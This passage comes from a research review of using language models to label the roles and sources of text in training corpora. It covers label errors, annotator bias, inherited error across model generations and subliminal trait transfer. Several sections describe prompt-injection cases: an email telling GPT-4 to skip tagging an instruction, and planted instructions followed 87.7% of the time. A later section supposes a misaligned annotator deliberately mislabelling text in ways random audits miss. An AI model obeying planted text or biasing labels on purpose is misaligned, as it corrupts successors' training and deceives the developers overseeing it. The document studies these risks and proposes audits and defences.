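At the same error rate, the systematic errors reduced accuracy more than twice as much as the random ones. Each result with wrong labels comes from a single run. The researchers also used the test examples to decide which options were easily confused, which may exaggerate the difference. A second language model disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. In about half of its disagreements on multiple-choice questions, it chose the easily confused option, so real labelling errors probably aren't random.

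Some models also tolerate random errors better than others. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), flipping 20% of the labels on positive and negative reviews lowered the accuracy of three language models by 0.6 to 3.7 points. Flipping 40% left Llama 2 at 85.1% but reduced Qwen2 to 57.7%, little better than guessing.

The evidence for pretraining is less direct. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) found that random noise in the corpus had little effect on the prediction loss of GPT-2 models, but that noise was in the text, not in labels describing it. A model can also fail in ways the loss doesn't show, as in the artificial-grammar experiments.

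The contrast is most extreme in reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that reversed the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions. A Qwen model reached 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. A Llama model, however, collapsed when only 30% were reversed. In another experiment, the checker wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

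The pattern of errors can matter even when the errors are random. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write code and reversed 10% of the test results that served as rewards. The model's best score was 0.891 when they reversed all the results for a problem together, 0.854 when they reversed results individually, and 0.900 with correct rewards. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about imperfect data and notes that real annotation errors are often systematic.

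Systematic errors are especially harmful in reinforcement learning because the model can learn to exploit them. A model in pretraining can't do this because it doesn't choose its text, but an attacker can still exploit the errors by choosing what the finished model reads. If the annotator regularly failed to mark politely worded commands, for example, an attacker could phrase commands politely.

Most of these experiments also used fairly common labels, so they don't show how well training works when a label is rare and most of the text given that label doesn't belong under it.

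### A bias towards the word "you"

Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, show how a systematic error can create a false pattern. They compared the labels of language models and human raters on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that people considered non-toxic, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged as toxic 12% of those without "you" or a similar word and 51% of those with at least four such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%.

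Haiku overestimates toxicity in comments that address someone, and these are more common deeper in a thread. Its labels therefore show toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the human labels show it falling by 0.12. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed about two thirds of the false rise, but showing Haiku the comment being answered made the rise larger. An annotator looking for instructions could easily have the same bias, since instructions and friendly advice both address the reader.

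The problem did not show up in overall agreement with the human raters. When both models were set to flag as many comments as the raters did, a version of Haiku agreed with the raters better than Google's Gemma did, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.26. Yet toxicity still rose with depth under Haiku's labels, while it fell under both Gemma's labels and the human ones. Yue and Vance prove that labels can produce a substantial false rise or fall even with a kappa of 0.9.

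### Text that misleads the annotator

Web authors can influence how their text is labeled because the annotator reads it. *CommandSans* demonstrates this on its own pipeline with an email that told GPT-4 to skip certain passages. GPT-4 returned the email without tagging the instruction the attacker wanted to hide. The finished filter therefore uses a small encoder that cannot follow instructions.

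In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) measured how often models follow instructions planted in their source text. They tested self-study, a process related to labelling, where a model creates training data by writing questions about a document and answering them from the same text. The team inserted a short instruction into the middle of 512 passages from each of three document collections, then tested six models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and 17 types of instruction. On average, 87.7% of the answers followed the planted instruction instead of the requested task. Without a filter, these answers would go into the training data. The figure describes the generated answers, not the behaviour of a model trained on them.

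Larger models were more likely to obey planted text that told them not to do their assigned task. The smallest Qwen3 model obeyed it 26% of the time, the 4-billion-parameter model 74% and the 32-billion-parameter model 95%. The smallest model obeyed less often mainly because it couldn't carry out the competing instruction. A developer who chooses a larger annotator to reduce ordinary mistakes might therefore make mistakes caused by planted text more likely.

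Text that contains no instructions can also distort the training data. When the team scattered copies of meaningless web markup through the documents, the models based between 53% and 85% of their questions on it, depending on the collection. Assigning each question to a specific sentence reduced the share to between 17% and 53%. An annotator that has to label every span can't choose which text to use, but the problem could return if a model selected the passages used to train a smaller classifier.

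The researchers also tried removing suspicious sentences before the models read the text:

| Filter | Planted instructions followed | Clean text kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 100% |
| Keywords and text patterns | 12.6% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 22.0% | 93.0% |
| Language model | 66.3% | 98.4% |

The keyword filter may have done well because the planted instructions used familiar wording, which an attacker could change. A relabelling pipeline also can't delete such sentences, because instructions to an AI are part of what it has to label. It could instead send them to an encoder or a person.

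### Checking and correcting the labels

A misled annotator can do less damage if it must choose from a fixed list of labels and software discards any changes it makes to the wording, as in *Who Argues What?* (2026), which used language models to tag political debates. A planted instruction then can't add text to the corpus, but it can still cause a wrong label. GPT-4's answer on the misleading email, for example, was wrong but in a valid format. To detect such failures, a developer could insert harmless test instructions into some documents and check that the annotator tags them. The annotator should also be unable to change the provenance that the crawler recorded, so that no web page can be mislabeled as a developer's message.

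Voting works well if annotators make independent errors. In the earlier example, a majority vote among three annotators, each finding 95% of instructions and wrongly flagging 2% of other spans, would find 99.3% of the instructions with about 1,170 false flags. The share of correct flags would rise from 32% to 89%. But in practice, models often make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier models acting as judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. All seven language models that Yue and Vance tested flagged "you" too often. Combining a language model with an encoder and simple rules might give more independent errors than combining several language models.

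The annotator can also leave a span unlabelled when the right label is uncertain. Korbak's team left about 1% of segments untagged without harming the model. "Unsure" needs to be recorded separately from "not an instruction", or instructions in unlabelled spans will be missed. But many of the unlabelled spans would be unattributed quotations, where a label would help most. Confidence scores also need checking against human labels. In Khan and Misri's experiment, an encoder trained on labels with 20% random errors had an average confidence 12 points below its accuracy, while training on the original labels put it about 7 points above.

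Human audits have to allow for rare labels, which a random sample would mostly miss. In the same example, checking 500 flagged spans would show the share of correct flags to within about four points. Missed instructions are harder to find, because only about one unflagged span in 1,900 contains one. Auditors should therefore look more often at spans that a second detector considers suspicious, then correct for having done so. Yue and Vance's auditing method, Threadsafe, takes this approach. In its simplest form, such an estimate of how common a label is would be

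estimate = (1/N) [Σ m_i + Σ (h_i − m_i) / p_i]

The first sum covers all N spans, and m_i is the model's prediction for span i. The second covers only the audited spans, where h_i is the human label and p_i is the probability of choosing that span for the audit. If every span could be chosen, the estimate is right on average no matter how biased the model is. In simulated audits, 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false rise in toxicity.

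An audit should also report errors separately for features that might mislead the annotator, such as imperatives, the word "you" and missing quotation marks. Matched pairs, in which one text gives a command directly and the other quotes it, are useful for this. Yadav and Bhardwaj count a pair as correct only if both labels are right, so an annotator that called everything a quotation would get half the sentences right but none of the pairs. On their use-and-mention sentences, the best simple classifier labelled 93% of sentences and 82% of pairs correctly.

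## Circularity when models label their successors' data

An annotator model may have the same weakness that relabelling is meant to correct. Ye and colleagues found that current models identify speakers more by style than by role markers. An annotator that does this would label text that sounds like a user as user text, whoever wrote it. A successor trained on those labels would learn the same confusion from official role markers, and could pass it on by labelling the next model's corpus.

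In Edelman's toy model, an annotator that judges purely by style always gives the marker r the same sign as the style evidence C. The successor then reaches the same judgement whatever weight w it puts on the marker, so training on the labelled text does not push it to rely on the marker.

### What a label can add to the text

Let X be the text of a document, S the true source of one of its spans and L the label. An annotator that sees only the text can find out about the source only through the text, so

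I(S; L | X) = 0

The label adds no information about the source beyond what the whole text already contains, however capable the annotator is. A better annotator gets closer to the best guess the text allows but can't improve on it.

A label from crawl records can add information that the text itself lacks. Suppose the wording of a sentence leaves a 70% chance that a forum member wrote it and a 30% chance that they pasted it from an email, which is 0.88 bits of uncertainty. If the forum's HTML reliably marks quotations, a label taken from the HTML removes all of that uncertainty. An annotator reading the plain text removes none of it, and if it always picks the likelier source, it will mislabel 30% of such sentences. These errors fall on the sentences whose style is misleading, which are the ones the successor most needs to learn from.

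Labels made from text alone can still help, because a model doesn't automatically work out everything that a text implies. A strong annotator can trace who is speaking through a long thread and label it for a successor that can't yet do so. The annotator can also read ahead. In the letting-agent thread, a comment after the email might be the first clear sign that the email was a quotation. With a label at the start of the email, the successor has this information before it reaches the comment. The label therefore adds information to the preceding text, which the successor uses to predict the next token, even though it adds none to the document as a whole.

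These labels can also teach the successor what a marker means. Once the successor is in use, the application supplies the marker from its own records, so the marker carries information that the text lacks. This works only if most of the training labels are right and some contradict what the text's style suggests. It also works only for labels that the application can supply. For a quotation inside a web page, the successor would depend on its own reading or on a classifier trained by the same annotator, so the circularity would remain.

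### A simple model of inherited error

Suppose each generation of models labels the corpus for the next. Let e(t) be the share of spans that generation t labels wrongly, a the share of new errors that each generation adds, and b the share of its predecessor's errors that it repeats. Then

e(t+1) = a + b·e(t)

If b is below 1, the error rate settles at a / (1 − b). The table assumes that a is 2% and that the first annotator, generation 0, also mislabels 2% of spans:

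| Share of errors repeated (b) | Generation 1 | Generation 5 | Generation 10 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0% | 3.9% | 4.0% | 4% |
| 90% | 3.8% | 9.4% | 13.7% | 20% |
| 100% | 4.0% | 12.0% | 22.0% | Keeps rising |

This is only an illustration. It assumes that a and b never change, that new errors never fall on the same spans as inherited ones, and that nobody corrects the labels between generations. It also treats all errors alike, although a model might repeat nearly all of its predecessor's style errors and hardly any of its random slips. Better annotators should add fewer new errors over time.

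The model assumes that inheritance is linear, which may not hold in practice. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses a strong student learning from a weak teacher in idealised two-layer networks. For one kind of target, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's. For other targets and training times, the improvement is smaller or absent. If the model's rule were e(t+1) = a + e(t)², the error would settle just above 2%.

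### Training answers from three different models

Chen and colleagues tested whether it matters which model writes the training data. For Meta-SecAlign, they had three models write both the preferred and the rejected answers: the Llama model they were about to train, OpenAI's older text-davinci-003, and GPT-5. The test compared generated text, not role labels.

| Test | Before training | Own answers | text-davinci-003 answers | GPT-5 answers |
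|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 59.8% | 84.5% | 15.5% | 57.7% |
| Web navigation tasks completed | 62.2% | 59.5% | 48.6% | 59.5% |
| SEP attacks that succeeded | 99.7% | 4.0% | 3.4% | 36.2% |
| InjecAgent attacks that succeeded | 53.8% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 28.5% |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0% | 7.7% |

Training on GPT-5's answers left the Llama model about as useful as before on most tests but far easier to attack, so measuring utility alone would have missed the problem. Chen and colleagues attribute the added vulnerability to the mismatch between the styles of GPT-5 and the Llama model. Part of the reason may be that the rejected answers showed how GPT-5 would obey a planted instruction, so training may have done less to discourage the Llama model's own way of obeying it.

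The original model had almost no resistance to planted instructions on SEP, but its own answers made good training data because it never had to decide which instruction to obey. It wrote the preferred answer from a clean prompt and the rejected answer from the planted instruction alone. A program then combined the two prompts and assigned the roles. In relabelling, the annotator would have to assign the roles itself, so this success doesn't show that a model can safely label data for its successor. GPT-5's poor result may not carry over to relabelling either, because a role label chosen from a fixed list has no writing style.

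### Students that do better than their teachers

Research on weak-to-strong generalisation deals with labels directly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned small models on correct labels, had them label new examples, and fine-tuned larger models on the results. They measured success as

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

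where the ceiling is the larger model's score when trained on correct labels. A student that merely copied its teacher would score 0.

The students nearly always beat their teachers. A GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half the gap on 22 language tasks, but students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Adding a loss term that rewarded confident predictions, even ones that contradicted the teacher, raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the gap between teacher and student was largest. These results suggest that b can be well below 1.

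How much of a teacher's error a student inherits depends on the kind of error. Burns and colleagues built sets of labels with the same accuracy but different mistakes. When the mistakes were random, the student averaged them out and became much more accurate than its labels, but it hardly improved on them when the mistakes came from a simpler model that it could imitate exactly. In the most extreme version, where every prompt included the teacher's answer as a stated opinion, the average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

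Errors based on style are probably among the easiest to imitate, because language models learn styles very well. Consistent with this, *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that, for simple linear learners, a student inherits the part of a teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, teachers with the same average error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 or 6, depending on whether the filtered or the inherited part is larger.

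Pretraining would also remove some of the students' advantages. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), earlier explanations of the students' success rely on greater capacity, stronger regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model simple) or stopping training before the student absorbs the teacher's errors. A successor may well have more capacity, but it would train on billions of labelled spans rather than stop early. Burns and colleagues saw large students start to copy their teachers' mistakes before finishing one pass through the data, and they point out that unlimited data should lead to perfect imitation. Their students also already understood the tasks from pretraining, whereas a model that sees role labels from the start of training has no such knowledge to weigh against a wrong label.

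Two of their findings are more encouraging. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, and a chain of models sometimes worked better than a single step. The chain is a form of pseudo-labelling, in which one model labels unlabelled examples and another trains on those labels. Burns and colleagues had a small model label chess puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled them for the next, with two intermediate models between the first and the last. Chaining improved results on chess, but helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on predicting preferences. Each student in the chain was larger than its teacher, so the results are weak evidence about successors of similar ability.

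### Model collapse

The best-known warning about training models on their predecessors' output concerns generated text. As *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse in 2024, in which repeated training on generated data can make a model lose parts of the original distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2025 that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions.

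The main assumption is that each generation's data replaces the last. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) shows that in linear models, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, as in the inherited-error model when b is 1. If developers instead keep the original data and add to it, the error stays below a fairly small constant. *Context Collapse* (2026) extends both results for linear regression, proving that the error almost surely grows without limit when data is replaced and that its expected value stays bounded when data accumulates. For language models, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise concludes that a loop with no real data collapses, while a mixture is safe if the share of synthetic data in each round stays below a task-dependent limit.

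Relabelling keeps the human text, so it shouldn't cause ordinary model collapse. But if each generation of models relabels the corpus from scratch, the labels are entirely synthetic every time. Keeping the old labels as well wouldn't have the same effect as keeping the original data in these studies, because a model produced those too. The equivalent of the original data would be labels from people or from reliable records.

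The review also reports that performance on rare cases deteriorates early in a collapse. Quotations within quotations and instructions to an AI are rare, so a developer who tracked only overall label accuracy could miss the first signs of collapse.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pass on preferences that its data doesn't appear to mention, which Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes their experiment, which used generated text. A teacher model, instructed in its system prompt to love cats, continued sequences of numbers. Software removed any answer containing anything but numbers, and a student model fine-tuned on the rest sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal.

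Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small added set, and that it depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and in 12.9% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% before training. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must start from the same initial weights. If so, a successor pretrained from new random weights would not show the effect.

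Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found exceptions to both claims. They got transfer while training all the weights of a small model, and they also got it between models with different initial weights, training data, sizes and designs. The table shows how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal was higher than that of every control student, and the typical increase in those cases:

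| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models was much weaker but occurred more often than chance would explain. In the Pythia models, replacing the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies preserved 40% to 92% of the effect between identical models. Much of that effect therefore didn't require meaningful sequences. The frequencies of an annotator's labels could also carry a hidden signal, although a short list of roles leaves much less room for one than the numbers did.

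Other experiments used labels or scores. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model with a strong visual preference wrote numerical labels for an unrelated task, and a student that started from the same model and was trained on those labels picked up part of the preference. The transfer could grow with the amount of labelled data, which matters for a corpus with billions of spans. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) reduced the signal to one bit per example. A neutral student wrote pairs of number sequences, and a judge told to love an animal chose the better sequence in each pair. Training the student on these choices moved it towards the judge's animal, and a second round strengthened the effect in some cases. The effect was unreliable across animals, and the student and judge were copies of the same model.

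A trait can also survive for many generations. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave a model a preference for owls and trained a chain of ten successors, each on number sequences written by the model before it. The first model mentioned owls in every test answer, the first successor in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. The share that survived each step rose from about 86% in the early generations to 93% in the later ones, so an estimate of b from the first few steps could be too low. With an empty system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its activations were still shifted towards the first model's. Every model in the chain started from the same weights, and the researchers had chosen two of the three chains because their teachers produced plenty of usable data.

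None of these studies pretrained a student from scratch on another model's labels. When the successor starts from new initial weights and the labels come from a short list of roles, a hidden preference seems less of a risk than an ordinary tendency to label by style, which can pass to the successor without a hidden channel.

### An annotator that biases labels on purpose

A misaligned annotator might mislabel text deliberately, for example by giving some AI-written passages more authority than they should have. Nobody appears to have tested this with role labels. The nearest evidence is that a judge's undesirable traits can reach a student model through scores alone. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) rewarded students according to how likely a judge found their made-up words or numbers. In 17 of 46 valid set-ups, the student moved measurably towards the judge's favourite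 animal. The shifts were small, and the paper's example of their scale is a 7% change in the relative likelihood of two animals' names. Kim and Choi then used judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and some of these dispositions appeared in the students' answers.

The researchers gave these judges their preferences, and software calculated the scores from the judges' probabilities. The experiments therefore show that bias can pass through very simple feedback, but not that a model would choose to spread it. An annotator that spread bias deliberately could make errors only in the cases that served its purpose.

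Such errors would be hard to find by random sampling. A trillion tokens divided into 50-token spans makes 20 billion spans. If an annotator mislabelled one in 10,000, the corpus would contain two million wrong labels, but a random check of 1,000 spans would have about a 90% chance of finding none. Comparing the annotator's labels with those of an unrelated model would be more effective, because the second model would be unlikely to make the same unusual errors.

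### Ways to break the circle

True source records are the most direct remedy, because they add information missing from the text. Besides page addresses and HTML, a developer may have logs from its own assistants, in which software recorded the role of every message. If records replaced half the annotator's labels and removed half its errors, b would in effect fall from 90% to 45%, and the error in the earlier model would settle at 3.6% instead of 20%. But this holds only if the records cover difficult spans as often as easy ones. A page's address doesn't reveal which text is an unmarked quotation, and a recorded author may be quoting someone else without saying so.

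A program can create difficult cases by inserting a command into a web page or one person's email into another's, and it can record every boundary and speaker as it does so. The text that follows must also respond to the true roles, and a model that confuses speakers might write the wrong response. Chen and colleagues' method suggests that a model could write the response before the program inserts the misleading passage, so the model would never have to judge the passage's role. However, programs leave patterns, such as the fixed position of the planted instructions in SecAlign's training data.

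Using annotators from different model families should help with faults specific to one family. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different family than the student, and Tang and colleagues found much less transfer between unrelated models. Mixing families would do little about a fault they share, such as relying on style. Li and Cai prove that disagreements between annotators show how their errors differ, but not the errors they all have in common. In one of their examples, any method without correct labels has at least a 50% chance, in the worse of two possible cases, of misjudging whether a model trained on an annotator's labels will improve on those labels, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

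A small set of correct labels is enough to choose between annotators. In Li and Cai's linear setting, the number needed depends on how many annotators there are and how much their results differ, not on the size of the student. For relabelling, this is an argument for a test set that people label once and developers reuse for every generation, keeping it unchanged and out of all training data. If each annotator labelled the test set for its successor, a successor that repeated all the annotator's mistakes would get a perfect score.

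With 1,000 random spans and a true error rate of 4%, the estimate would be accurate to within about 1.2 points, which is easily enough to distinguish 4% from 20%. Measuring b would take more work, since only about 40 of those spans would contain errors. A developer could collect several hundred spans that the annotator got wrong and count how many the successor gets wrong in the same way. Training a second successor without the labels would show how many of these mistakes the first would have made anyway. Style can mislead people too, so the set should include spans whose source is on record.

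The test set and the corpus both need examples whose style deliberately mismatches their marker. An annotator that judges by style will never produce such examples, so they have to come from records or from a program. They also need a separate score, because a successor that inherited the annotator's reliance on style could do well on everything else.
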